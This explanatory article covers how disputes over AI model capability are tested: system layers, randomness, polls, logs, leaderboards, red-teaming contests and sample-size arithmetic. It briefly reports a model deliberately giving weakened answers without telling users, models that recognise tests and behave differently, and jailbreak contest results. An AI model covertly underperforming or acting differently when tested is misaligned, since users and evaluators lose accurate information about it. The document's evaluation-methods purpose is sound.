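# Rapid public testing of disputed claims about what AI models can do

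## What people disagree about when they disagree about a model

In a rapid public evaluation, someone tests a disputed claim about an AI model within days or weeks of the dispute and publishes the test with its method. The models are large language models, which generate text, computer code and commands for other software. A small number of companies offer them to the public and to businesses. People who use, sell, study or regulate these models often disagree about what a particular model can do. The company that built the model is usually best placed to find out, but it also has the most to gain or lose from the answer.

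Most of the disputes take one of three forms.

- "It has got worse." When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its ChatGPT chatbot in August 2025, users posted examples of the new model failing at simple mathematics and geography and asked for the older models back, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).
- "It can do what others cannot." OpenAI's rival Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.
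- "It is dangerous." On June 12, 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and on Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards.

Each claim needs a different comparison. To check a decline, a tester compares the model with itself at an earlier date. To check a unique ability, the tester compares it with its current rivals and gives each a fair setup. Danger is harder to check, because the tester must measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. People in these disputes switch from one comparison to another. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic responded to the claim that Fable 5 was dangerous by comparing it with other models. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried, including the small Claude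 Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon's researchers. This is good evidence that this particular bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but much weaker evidence about what Fable 5 could do for them if its safeguards failed altogether.

### The system behind the name

A name like "GPT-5" covers several layers of software and hardware, and a change in any of them can look to a user like a change in the model.

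The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers who call a model through a company's programming interface (API) can often ask for a snapshot, a dated version that the company promises not to change. But many model names are only aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, lists gpt-5.6 as an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. The GPT-5 of 2025 was a collection of models with an automatic switch that chose between a fast one and slower ones that reason at length. When the switch broke for part of a day during launch week, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", in the words of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and this did not require any change to the weights.

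The company places its own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. Adding one line to it can make the model perform worse. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Anthropic found that a new instruction to keep answers short was associated with a 3% drop on one of its evaluations, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The harness is the software that turns a model into a product such as a coding agent by giving it instructions and tools and handling memory. Switching the harness can change a model's score by more than the differences many disputes are about. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

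Reasoning effort is a setting for how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Users may not know which level they have, and the setting can get lost on the way. Epoch AI found that one hosting service, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the right value from the intermediary OpenRouter, so that an open OpenAI model performed the same at all three levels. (OpenRouter had paid for the tests on its platform.)

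Disagreements about a model can also come from how it is served, meaning the chips it runs on and the software that feeds them. Outsiders can isolate the effect of serving for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because many hosts run identical weights. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) set up its own reference copies and compared commercial hosts against them. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use where the reference copy scored 37%. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on scientific questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Outsiders can't make this comparison for OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models because they can't build a reference copy.

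The outermost layer is the safeguard classifier, a separate filter that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. A blocked request may go to a weaker model instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, by the company's own measurement. A doctor who compared the product's answers in July and September could have mistaken this change for an improvement in the model's medical knowledge. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the model's successors, also run classifiers on every request.

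Users can see those fallbacks, but at launch Fable 5 also had a restriction they could not see. It gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI systems without notifying users, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. It apologized and reversed the policy within about a day of the release. An AI researcher who tested Fable 5 on those tasks without having read the document closely would have mistaken the effects of the restriction for limits in the model's ability.

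### Capability and behaviour

A model's behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt and setup, while its capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it in the best known way. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an analysis written during a 2023 dispute over that model, bases the distinction on how companies make chatbots. Companies pre-train a model once, over months, which gives it its capabilities. They fine-tune it cheaply and often, which brings out some of those capabilities and suppresses others. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot between updates while its capabilities stay the same.

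That account is slightly out of date, because companies now rely on later stages of training for much of their models' reasoning ability, so capability can also rise after pre-training. The distinction still holds, but it is a weaker defence than companies might like. According to the same analysis, a customer whose prompts have stopped working gets little comfort from hearing that the model still has the ability.

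Testers infer a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort they use to bring a capability out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about capability which leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which differences in elicitation on some tasks mattered much more than differences between model versions. Success and failure are therefore unequal evidence, and this asymmetry recurs in nearly every dispute. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, provided it did not simply have the answer in its training data, whereas a failure shows only that this attempt at elicitation did not work.

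Models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers tune their models to benchmarks, and once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says this regularly happens to new benchmarks. It also notes that some leading models can now recognise a test and respond differently to it, which is another reason the behaviour testers record can differ from the behaviour users get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges current methods unreliable for assessing both capabilities and behavioural tendencies, and finds that benchmark scores do not reliably predict what happens in real use.

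### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Suppose every layer stays fixed. Two runs of the same prompt can still differ, because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token partly by chance. The model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

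T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. In a chat, a different choice may change only the wording. But an agent that escalates a case instead of looking up the order receives different information from then on, so the two runs diverge.

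Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, does not guarantee identical outputs. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many other customers' requests share the chip. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of chips can also alter the output through rounding, even without deliberate randomness.

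Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Results on single tasks vary far more than averages do. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-building agents, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

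Users see how a model does on single tasks, and the result can change from one attempt to the next. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding model solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. On about 37% of problems, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so two people could try the same problem on the same afternoon and honestly report opposite results.

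### How much a piece of evidence should count

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false, and it tells a reader how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone claims that an update has cut a coding model's true score by three points. A tester runs the benchmark once before the update and once after, and sees a drop of at least three points. If single runs vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical figure in the SWE-bench experiment, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A drop that large would occur half the time if the claim is true and about 8% of the time if nothing has changed, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 6. Someone who initially gave the claim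 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should now give it odds of about 0.7 to 1, or a 41% chance.

With five runs on each side and the same average drop, the ratio rises to roughly 640 and the probability to about 99%. Repeating the runs takes less effort than arguing about them, but it only helps rule out chance. If the tester also switched harness between the two sets of runs, the drop may come from the harness, and repeating the runs won't reveal that.

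By the same arithmetic, a wave of complaints can be weak evidence that a model has got worse. The software developer Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off than that the model had got worse. If complaints are nearly as common when a model hasn't changed as when it has got worse, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A company's reassuring test result is weak evidence for a similar reason if the company would not have published an alarming one.

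### Who can test what

Users of the product can report that something went wrong on a task they know well from their own work, and benchmarks may not cover that task. But they rarely control the system prompt, the harness or the routing, and they cannot rerun last month's version. Outside researchers who pay for API access can hold more of the settings constant and repeat a test hundreds of times, for as long as the snapshot exists. They are still subject to the company's safeguards and rate limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the safeguards can hide what a model is capable of and that the rate limits can leave too few runs for a statistically sound result.

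Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research sometimes get access to a model before release. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs, and sometimes also read the model's written reasoning or test a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds limited retraining and a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model. Evaluators usually get only black-box access, and only for a short time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

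As that case shows, government bodies do not necessarily get more time, but they can get access that others lack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 during the export-control dispute. The public learned of its favourable verdict from Anthropic, an interested party. CAISI is also drafting guidance on how to run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the 2026 notice that introduced the draft, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

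Only the company has the weights, the records of every change and the traffic logs. It can swap one layer at a time and see how the model's behavior changes. It can still miss problems, as in the Claude Code case, when Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults its customers were describing.

### Rapid, public, and the price of each

Speed matters because people act on disputed claims before the dispute is settled, for example by cancelling subscriptions or imposing export controls. But outside evaluators already tend to get only days or weeks, and Charnock and colleagues judge that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, with no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Disputes at launch are the hardest to settle quickly. Epoch AI found that hosting services served a newer model noticeably worse than an established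 one, so a model's first scores may partly measure bugs that its hosts will fix within weeks.

A public test has to be reported in enough detail for other people to repeat it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists what a report should contain: the version of the system, its environment, the tasks, the elicitation, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. A company can publish all of this at little risk in response to a complaint about coding quality, but for a claim about weapons or hacking, details of the elicitation may themselves be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts can expose information about specific pathogens or weak points in the safeguards. They suggest redacting the transcripts or showing the full record only to evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements. Either way, the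 wider public has to take part of the result on trust.

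## User reports, polls and crowd testing

Users can publish what they find without anyone's permission, so their evidence usually reaches the public first. Its quality varies widely, depending mostly on whether anyone recorded the model's successes as well as its failures.

### Complaints and polls

In November 2026 the technology site Android Authority published a reader poll on whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reported more than 1,200 votes in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Over 60% said Gemini had got worse, just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use it.

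Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll doesn't have the margin of error of a random sample of that size, which would be less than three percentage points. The poll opened on October 14 in an article headed *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*, which called Gemini "horrendous" as a voice assistant and quoted several Reddit complaints before readers reached the question. People annoyed with Gemini had more reason to open that article and vote. Suppose only 20% of readers think Gemini has got worse, but each of them is six times as likely to vote as anyone else. The poll would then show 60% saying it had got worse.

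Google had also changed the product a few days earlier. Walker (2026) reports in *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* that free users lost access to the newer models and subscribers to the $4.99 AI Plus plan lost the Pro models, while people on more expensive plans kept their access. Free users who voted that Gemini had got worse may well have been right, even if Google had not altered any of the models. The poll had no question about which plan voters were on, so free users' votes cannot be separated from the rest.

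Complaints on social media have a further problem, which is that they lack a denominator. Roughly,

complaints = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report

and a doubling on the left can come from a doubling of any term on the right. Using the share of posts that are negative, instead of their number, removes the first term but not the third. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. Among posts that mentioned a single chatbot, the negative share for OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%. Over the same three years OpenAI went from the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.1, so the trend can hardly be a measure of what its models could do. Posters also react to things other than quality. The release of DeepSeek's R1 was followed by a 16-point rise in negative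 posts, in a discussion that mixed praise for the engineering with worries about censorship and access.

One reason for growing discontent is that the novelty wears off, as some observers suspected in 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". From May 2023 to August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from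 the start than those who first voted in 2023.

Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Users also bring harder tasks to a model as they learn what it can do, so it fails more often even if it hasn't changed. This seems to explain little of the rise on Chatbot Arena, because the rise also appeared on easy English prompts and after adjustment for seven measures of difficulty. The study's data contain no prompt text and identify voters only by internet address. It is still good evidence that users will complain more and more about a model that never changes, though it can't show that a particular wave of complaints is unfounded.

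User complaints are more useful as leads than as measurements. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app at Google, asked users on X what it still did badly. He had more than 1,700 replies by the next morning and responded to a top-ten list of complaints, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). Nobody could calculate a failure rate from those replies, but they gave Google a list of things to check.

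### The Claude Code logs

A user's logs can be better evidence than a poll because they also cover the sessions nobody complained about. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on the developer site GitHub about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She wrote that Claude had regressed until it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The unsigned blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to another engineer, Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the attached report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), from Vanik's logs.

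The logs covered 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1, with 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening or changing a file. They show a large change in how the agent worked:

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
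| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo blames a fall in the model's intermediate text, which Anthropic calls thinking. Laurenzo argues that with less thinking, the model takes the easiest step available, editing without reading and stopping before it has finished. Claude Code began to hide the thinking from the logs on March 5, so Laurenzo estimated its length from the signature that each block still carried. The signature is a string whose length closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971 over 7,146 blocks where both were visible). On this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to about 720 in late February, a fall of 67%, and to about 600 after March 12.

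The report's author, posting as "noxa" in *Issue*, a discussion of the complaint on the forum Hacker News, went further and accused Anthropic of varying the thinking subscribers got according to server load, and of hiding it so that no one would notice.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, answered within hours under the name bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changed only what users saw, not the thinking itself, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed the logs. He pointed to two changes that Anthropic had made openly. On February 9, "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think, became the default. On March 3, the default reasoning effort went down to medium, which he called the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. Anyone could undo both changes in the settings.

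Cherny's point about hidden text is a fair warning about the March figures, but it doesn't explain the 67% fall, because the logs still contained all of the thinking in late February. The effort setting also came too late to explain that fall. The model probably did think less, and the most likely cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced the day after the baseline period ended. Cherny shifted the same day on the separate question of whether the model thought too little. He read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions were already set to high effort. The model had produced no reasoning at all on the turns where it made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that the results were still poor.

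By then Cherny had closed the original complaint, which several users resented. They had evidence for the symptoms, since counts of reads, edits and interruptions, which anyone with the logs can repeat, had moved in the direction they described. Anthropic later traced the wider complaints to three faults of its own, but the earliest dates from March 4, so they don't explain the February part of the decline.

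The accusation that Anthropic rationed thinking when demand was high remained unproven. If it had, users should have got more thinking outside working hours, but in Vanik's logs from March 8 onwards they got about 18% less. The report emphasizes an almost ninefold gap between the best and worst hours of the day, but the best hour contains only 13 blocks of thinking. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has said publicly that it does not degrade its models to cope with demand. Outsiders couldn't check this denial, and Anthropic had a strong interest in being believed at a time when it was suffering outages and tightening usage limits.

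A more basic problem with the logs is that the work changed along with the software. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he went up to ten or more across ten projects, on a codebase that had grown by 191,000 lines in a single weekend. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether fifty agents writing code at that speed had left a mess that no model could maintain. The baseline is also small, since the percentages in the report imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. Within the good period, the ratio of reads to edits had already dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint is about, in February, so the earliest of the good sessions must have run on an older model.

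One of the report's most quoted figures should be set aside. Vanik had written a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and force the agent to continue. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to the problem and added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that no one was counting. The breakdowns also don't match the total of 173, since the one by category sums to 149 and the one by day to 176.

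A rerun could have settled much of this. Vanik had the old code, so he could have given the agent a few dozen of February's tasks again from the same starting point, both with adaptive thinking on and with it off. Only the disputed setting would have differed between the runs.

### Voting on anonymous models

Crowd leaderboards remove some of these problems by design, because the site picks the two models, hides their names and records every vote. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated d points above another should win this share of the decisive votes between them:

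1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the time, and a lead of 220 points means winning about 78%. Many arguments about which model is "the best" concern leads closer to 20 points than to 220.

Comparisons of this kind are much more stable over time than verdicts on a single model. In the 2024 votes that Chen and colleagues studied, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had raised their standards for all models. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that watches its users' ratings for signs of a regression could make a similar correction by having people rate a few frozen models alongside the current one.

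Voters' preferences in a chat are only loosely related to a model's abilities, and developers can tune a model to suit those preferences. In April 2025 Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417, which put it second on LMArena. That rating belonged to an unreleased "experimental" version tuned for conversation. Users noticed that its answers were long and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes, revised its rules and added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

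Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If all 27 were equally good, with independent random errors in their ratings, the top one would score on average about two standard errors above its true level. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said that testing before release was open to every developer. That addresses the complaint about favouritism, but any company that publishes only the best of many variants still gets an inflated score. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen model after its release, and counting only those, would remove this bias.

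### Contests to break a model

In a public red-teaming contest, organisers offer prizes to anyone who can make a model break its rules. In spring 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one on 22 AI agents with Britain's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of them successful.

That success rate, about 3.3%, depends at least as much on the contestants as on the agents, because the contestants were skilled, paid for success and free to repeat whatever had worked. It is far too high for ordinary customers, who hardly ever attack a product, and far too low for a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all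 the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

The contest did establish that each of those agents could be made to break its rules. One success is enough to show this, provided that other people can reproduce it. That requires publishing or privately sharing the exact prompt, the version, the settings and the number of attempts it took. A screenshot is not sufficient evidence, nor is a success that no one can repeat in fifty tries.

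Failing to find an example is much weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its safeguard classifiers, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on every forbidden question in the test. In February 2025 the company opened an updated version to the public for about a week, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in reporting that its safeguards held, which makes its account of how they failed more credible.

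How much an example can settle therefore depends on the claim. One example is enough to show that a model can be made to do X. One example of a rival doing X is enough to disprove the claim that no other model can, as happened with the exploit demonstration in the Fable 5 dispute. Examples of failure can't show on their own that a model has got worse, because that claim compares two rates. A model that fails 10% of the time will keep giving its users real failures to report whether it used to fail 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, so even ten thousand screenshots of wrong answers don't establish a decline.

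Examples from users can still help an investigator find the cause of a decline, though someone else has to measure the decline. When Anthropic repaired Claude Code in April 2026, it credited users who had sent in their sessions through the feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

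## Repeated tests by outsiders

An outsider can measure a decline by giving a model the same tasks on two dates and comparing the scores. This requires either continued access to the old version or results saved before anyone complained. A lower score must mean worse work, and there must be enough tasks to rule out luck. The most widely shared tests of this kind have used unsuitable tasks, too few tasks, or both.

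### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023 many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that looked like proof to many people. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots that OpenAI offered through its API. Its most striking result was that the June snapshot did far worse at telling whether a number is prime.

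The first version of this test had 500 questions like "Is 17077 prime?", and all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100%, and a program that always answers "composite" (not prime) scores 0%. Neither program can do any arithmetic. In general,

accuracy = w × s + (1 − w) × c

where w is the share of primes in the test, s is the share of primes the model gets right and c is the share of composites it gets right. With w = 1 the last term disappears, so a model loses nothing by calling every composite prime. With equal numbers of primes and composites, both programs score 50%.

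While the paper was still going viral, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who write a book and newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, repeated the test with composite numbers, which the paper had left out. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they describe giving 500 of them to the same snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

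Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their own test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure is plainly guessing. The snapshot called almost every number composite, so it was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. (The paper says it answered "composite" 99.7% of the time, but the two shares it adds together, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.)

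The March figure is harder to interpret, because it depends on which composites are in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor had used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study drew its composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. Someone who answered "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for all others would score about 84% on the revised test, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. This explains how the same snapshot could look competent in one test and very poor in the other, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. The transcripts also fit this explanation. For 19997, the March snapshot listed every prime it needed to try and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions.

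The two groups agreed on one finding. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the June snapshot had stopped doing so. Its average answer was 3.9 characters long, down from 638 in March. To see how much this mattered, the revised study asked the questions both with and without the instruction. It also added a second mathematical task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short range. (A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.)

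| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, asked to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, asked only for the answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Most of the decline appears where the March snapshot wrote out its steps and the June snapshot didn't. On happy numbers, the June snapshot was slightly better when neither wrote out its steps. These results strongly suggest that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they are weak evidence that it had lost any ability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that bringing out the ability now required slightly different prompts.

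The programming test had a different flaw. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent GPT-4's unedited answers to 50 easy problems to an automatic judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. For the revised paper, they removed the marks and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would still have failed in June, although the programs themselves had probably improved. Formatting can also produce a false gain. On a test where GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia through a ready-made agent, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the agent could not read the format of its March answers.

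The study still supports the claim that an update changed GPT-4's behaviour a great deal within three months, for better or worse depending on the task. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March but 22.1% in June. The share of forbidden questions it answered directly under a popular jailbreak fell from 78% to 31%. For GPT-3.5, the study also measured how much of the change was due to chance by running the same snapshot twice. The model changed its answers to 27% of survey questions between March and June, but to 2.8% and 7.0% between runs of the same snapshot.

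The study could not show that OpenAI was secretly weakening GPT-4 to save money, which is what many readers took from it. OpenAI had openly labelled the two snapshots as different versions, and Zaharia confirmed that the authors weren't alleging deliberate degradation. They had also published all their prompts and the models' responses, so critics could find the flaw quickly.

### BridgeBench

In April 2026, when complaints about Claude Code were at their height, a benchmark company repeated the mistake of comparing scores from unequal tests. BridgeMind, which runs a leaderboard called BridgeBench, announced on X that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED", using a gaming term for "deliberately weakened". A week earlier, the model had scored 83.3% and ranked second on the site's test for hallucination, or made-up information. On a retest, it scored 68.3% and ranked tenth. BridgeMind took the drop as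 proof that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning. The company depends on people visiting its leaderboard, so it gains from dramatic results like this.

bratao (2026) shared the post on Hacker News on April 12, in *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops*. Within two hours, a commenter objected that BridgeMind had not said how many runs it did. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found a worse problem. The first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from one fabrication in one task, which BridgeMind had run only once.

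Calcraft's figure for the first run doesn't match the 83.3% on the leaderboard, so he was probably using a slightly different score. Taken at face value, his figure for the second run implies that the model averaged about 64% on the 24 added tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from the test becoming harder.

Anthropic hadn't commented on the claim by April 13. It could have replied briefly, because anyone with API access could have rerun the same 30 tasks. But nobody had run the 24 added tasks the week before, so the available data could show only that BridgeMind's evidence was bad. Opus 4.6 may still have got worse in some other way, and the six tasks run in both weeks are far too few to rule that out.

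### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a model passes each task with probability p, and a tester draws n tasks at random from some large collection. The measured score then varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When the tester compares two runs, each on its own n tasks, the errors of both runs count:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For two runs of 30 tasks at 70% accuracy, this comes to 11.8 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, or about ±23 points, so two such runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by 15 points. BridgeMind's actual comparison, with 6 tasks on one side, has a margin of about ±34 points, though the formula is only rough for a sample that small. GPT-4's improvement from 52% to 70% on 50 programming problems might also have been luck, since its margin is about ±19 points.

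A tester who wants to be able to detect a drop must also decide how often the test may miss one. The usual choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of the chosen size, called 80% power. The required number of tasks per run is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the size of the drop. A realistic target for d is 3 points, since Anthropic found a 3% drop in its own tests of one change to Claude Code. At 70% accuracy the formula gives 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,700 tasks in each run. Halving the size of the drop quadruples the number.

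Those 3,700 tasks assume that the two runs use different tasks. Using the same tasks for both is much more efficient, because some tasks are simply easier than others and this difference then cancels out. Tasks that the model passes both times, or fails both times, say nothing about a change. All the information is in the tasks whose result changes. If a share b of tasks goes from pass to fail and a share c goes from fail to pass, the drop is b − c and the number of tasks needed is about

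n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

Suppose 10% of tasks change result, 6.5% for the worse and 3.5% for the better. The drop is again 3 points, but about 860 tasks are now enough to detect it.

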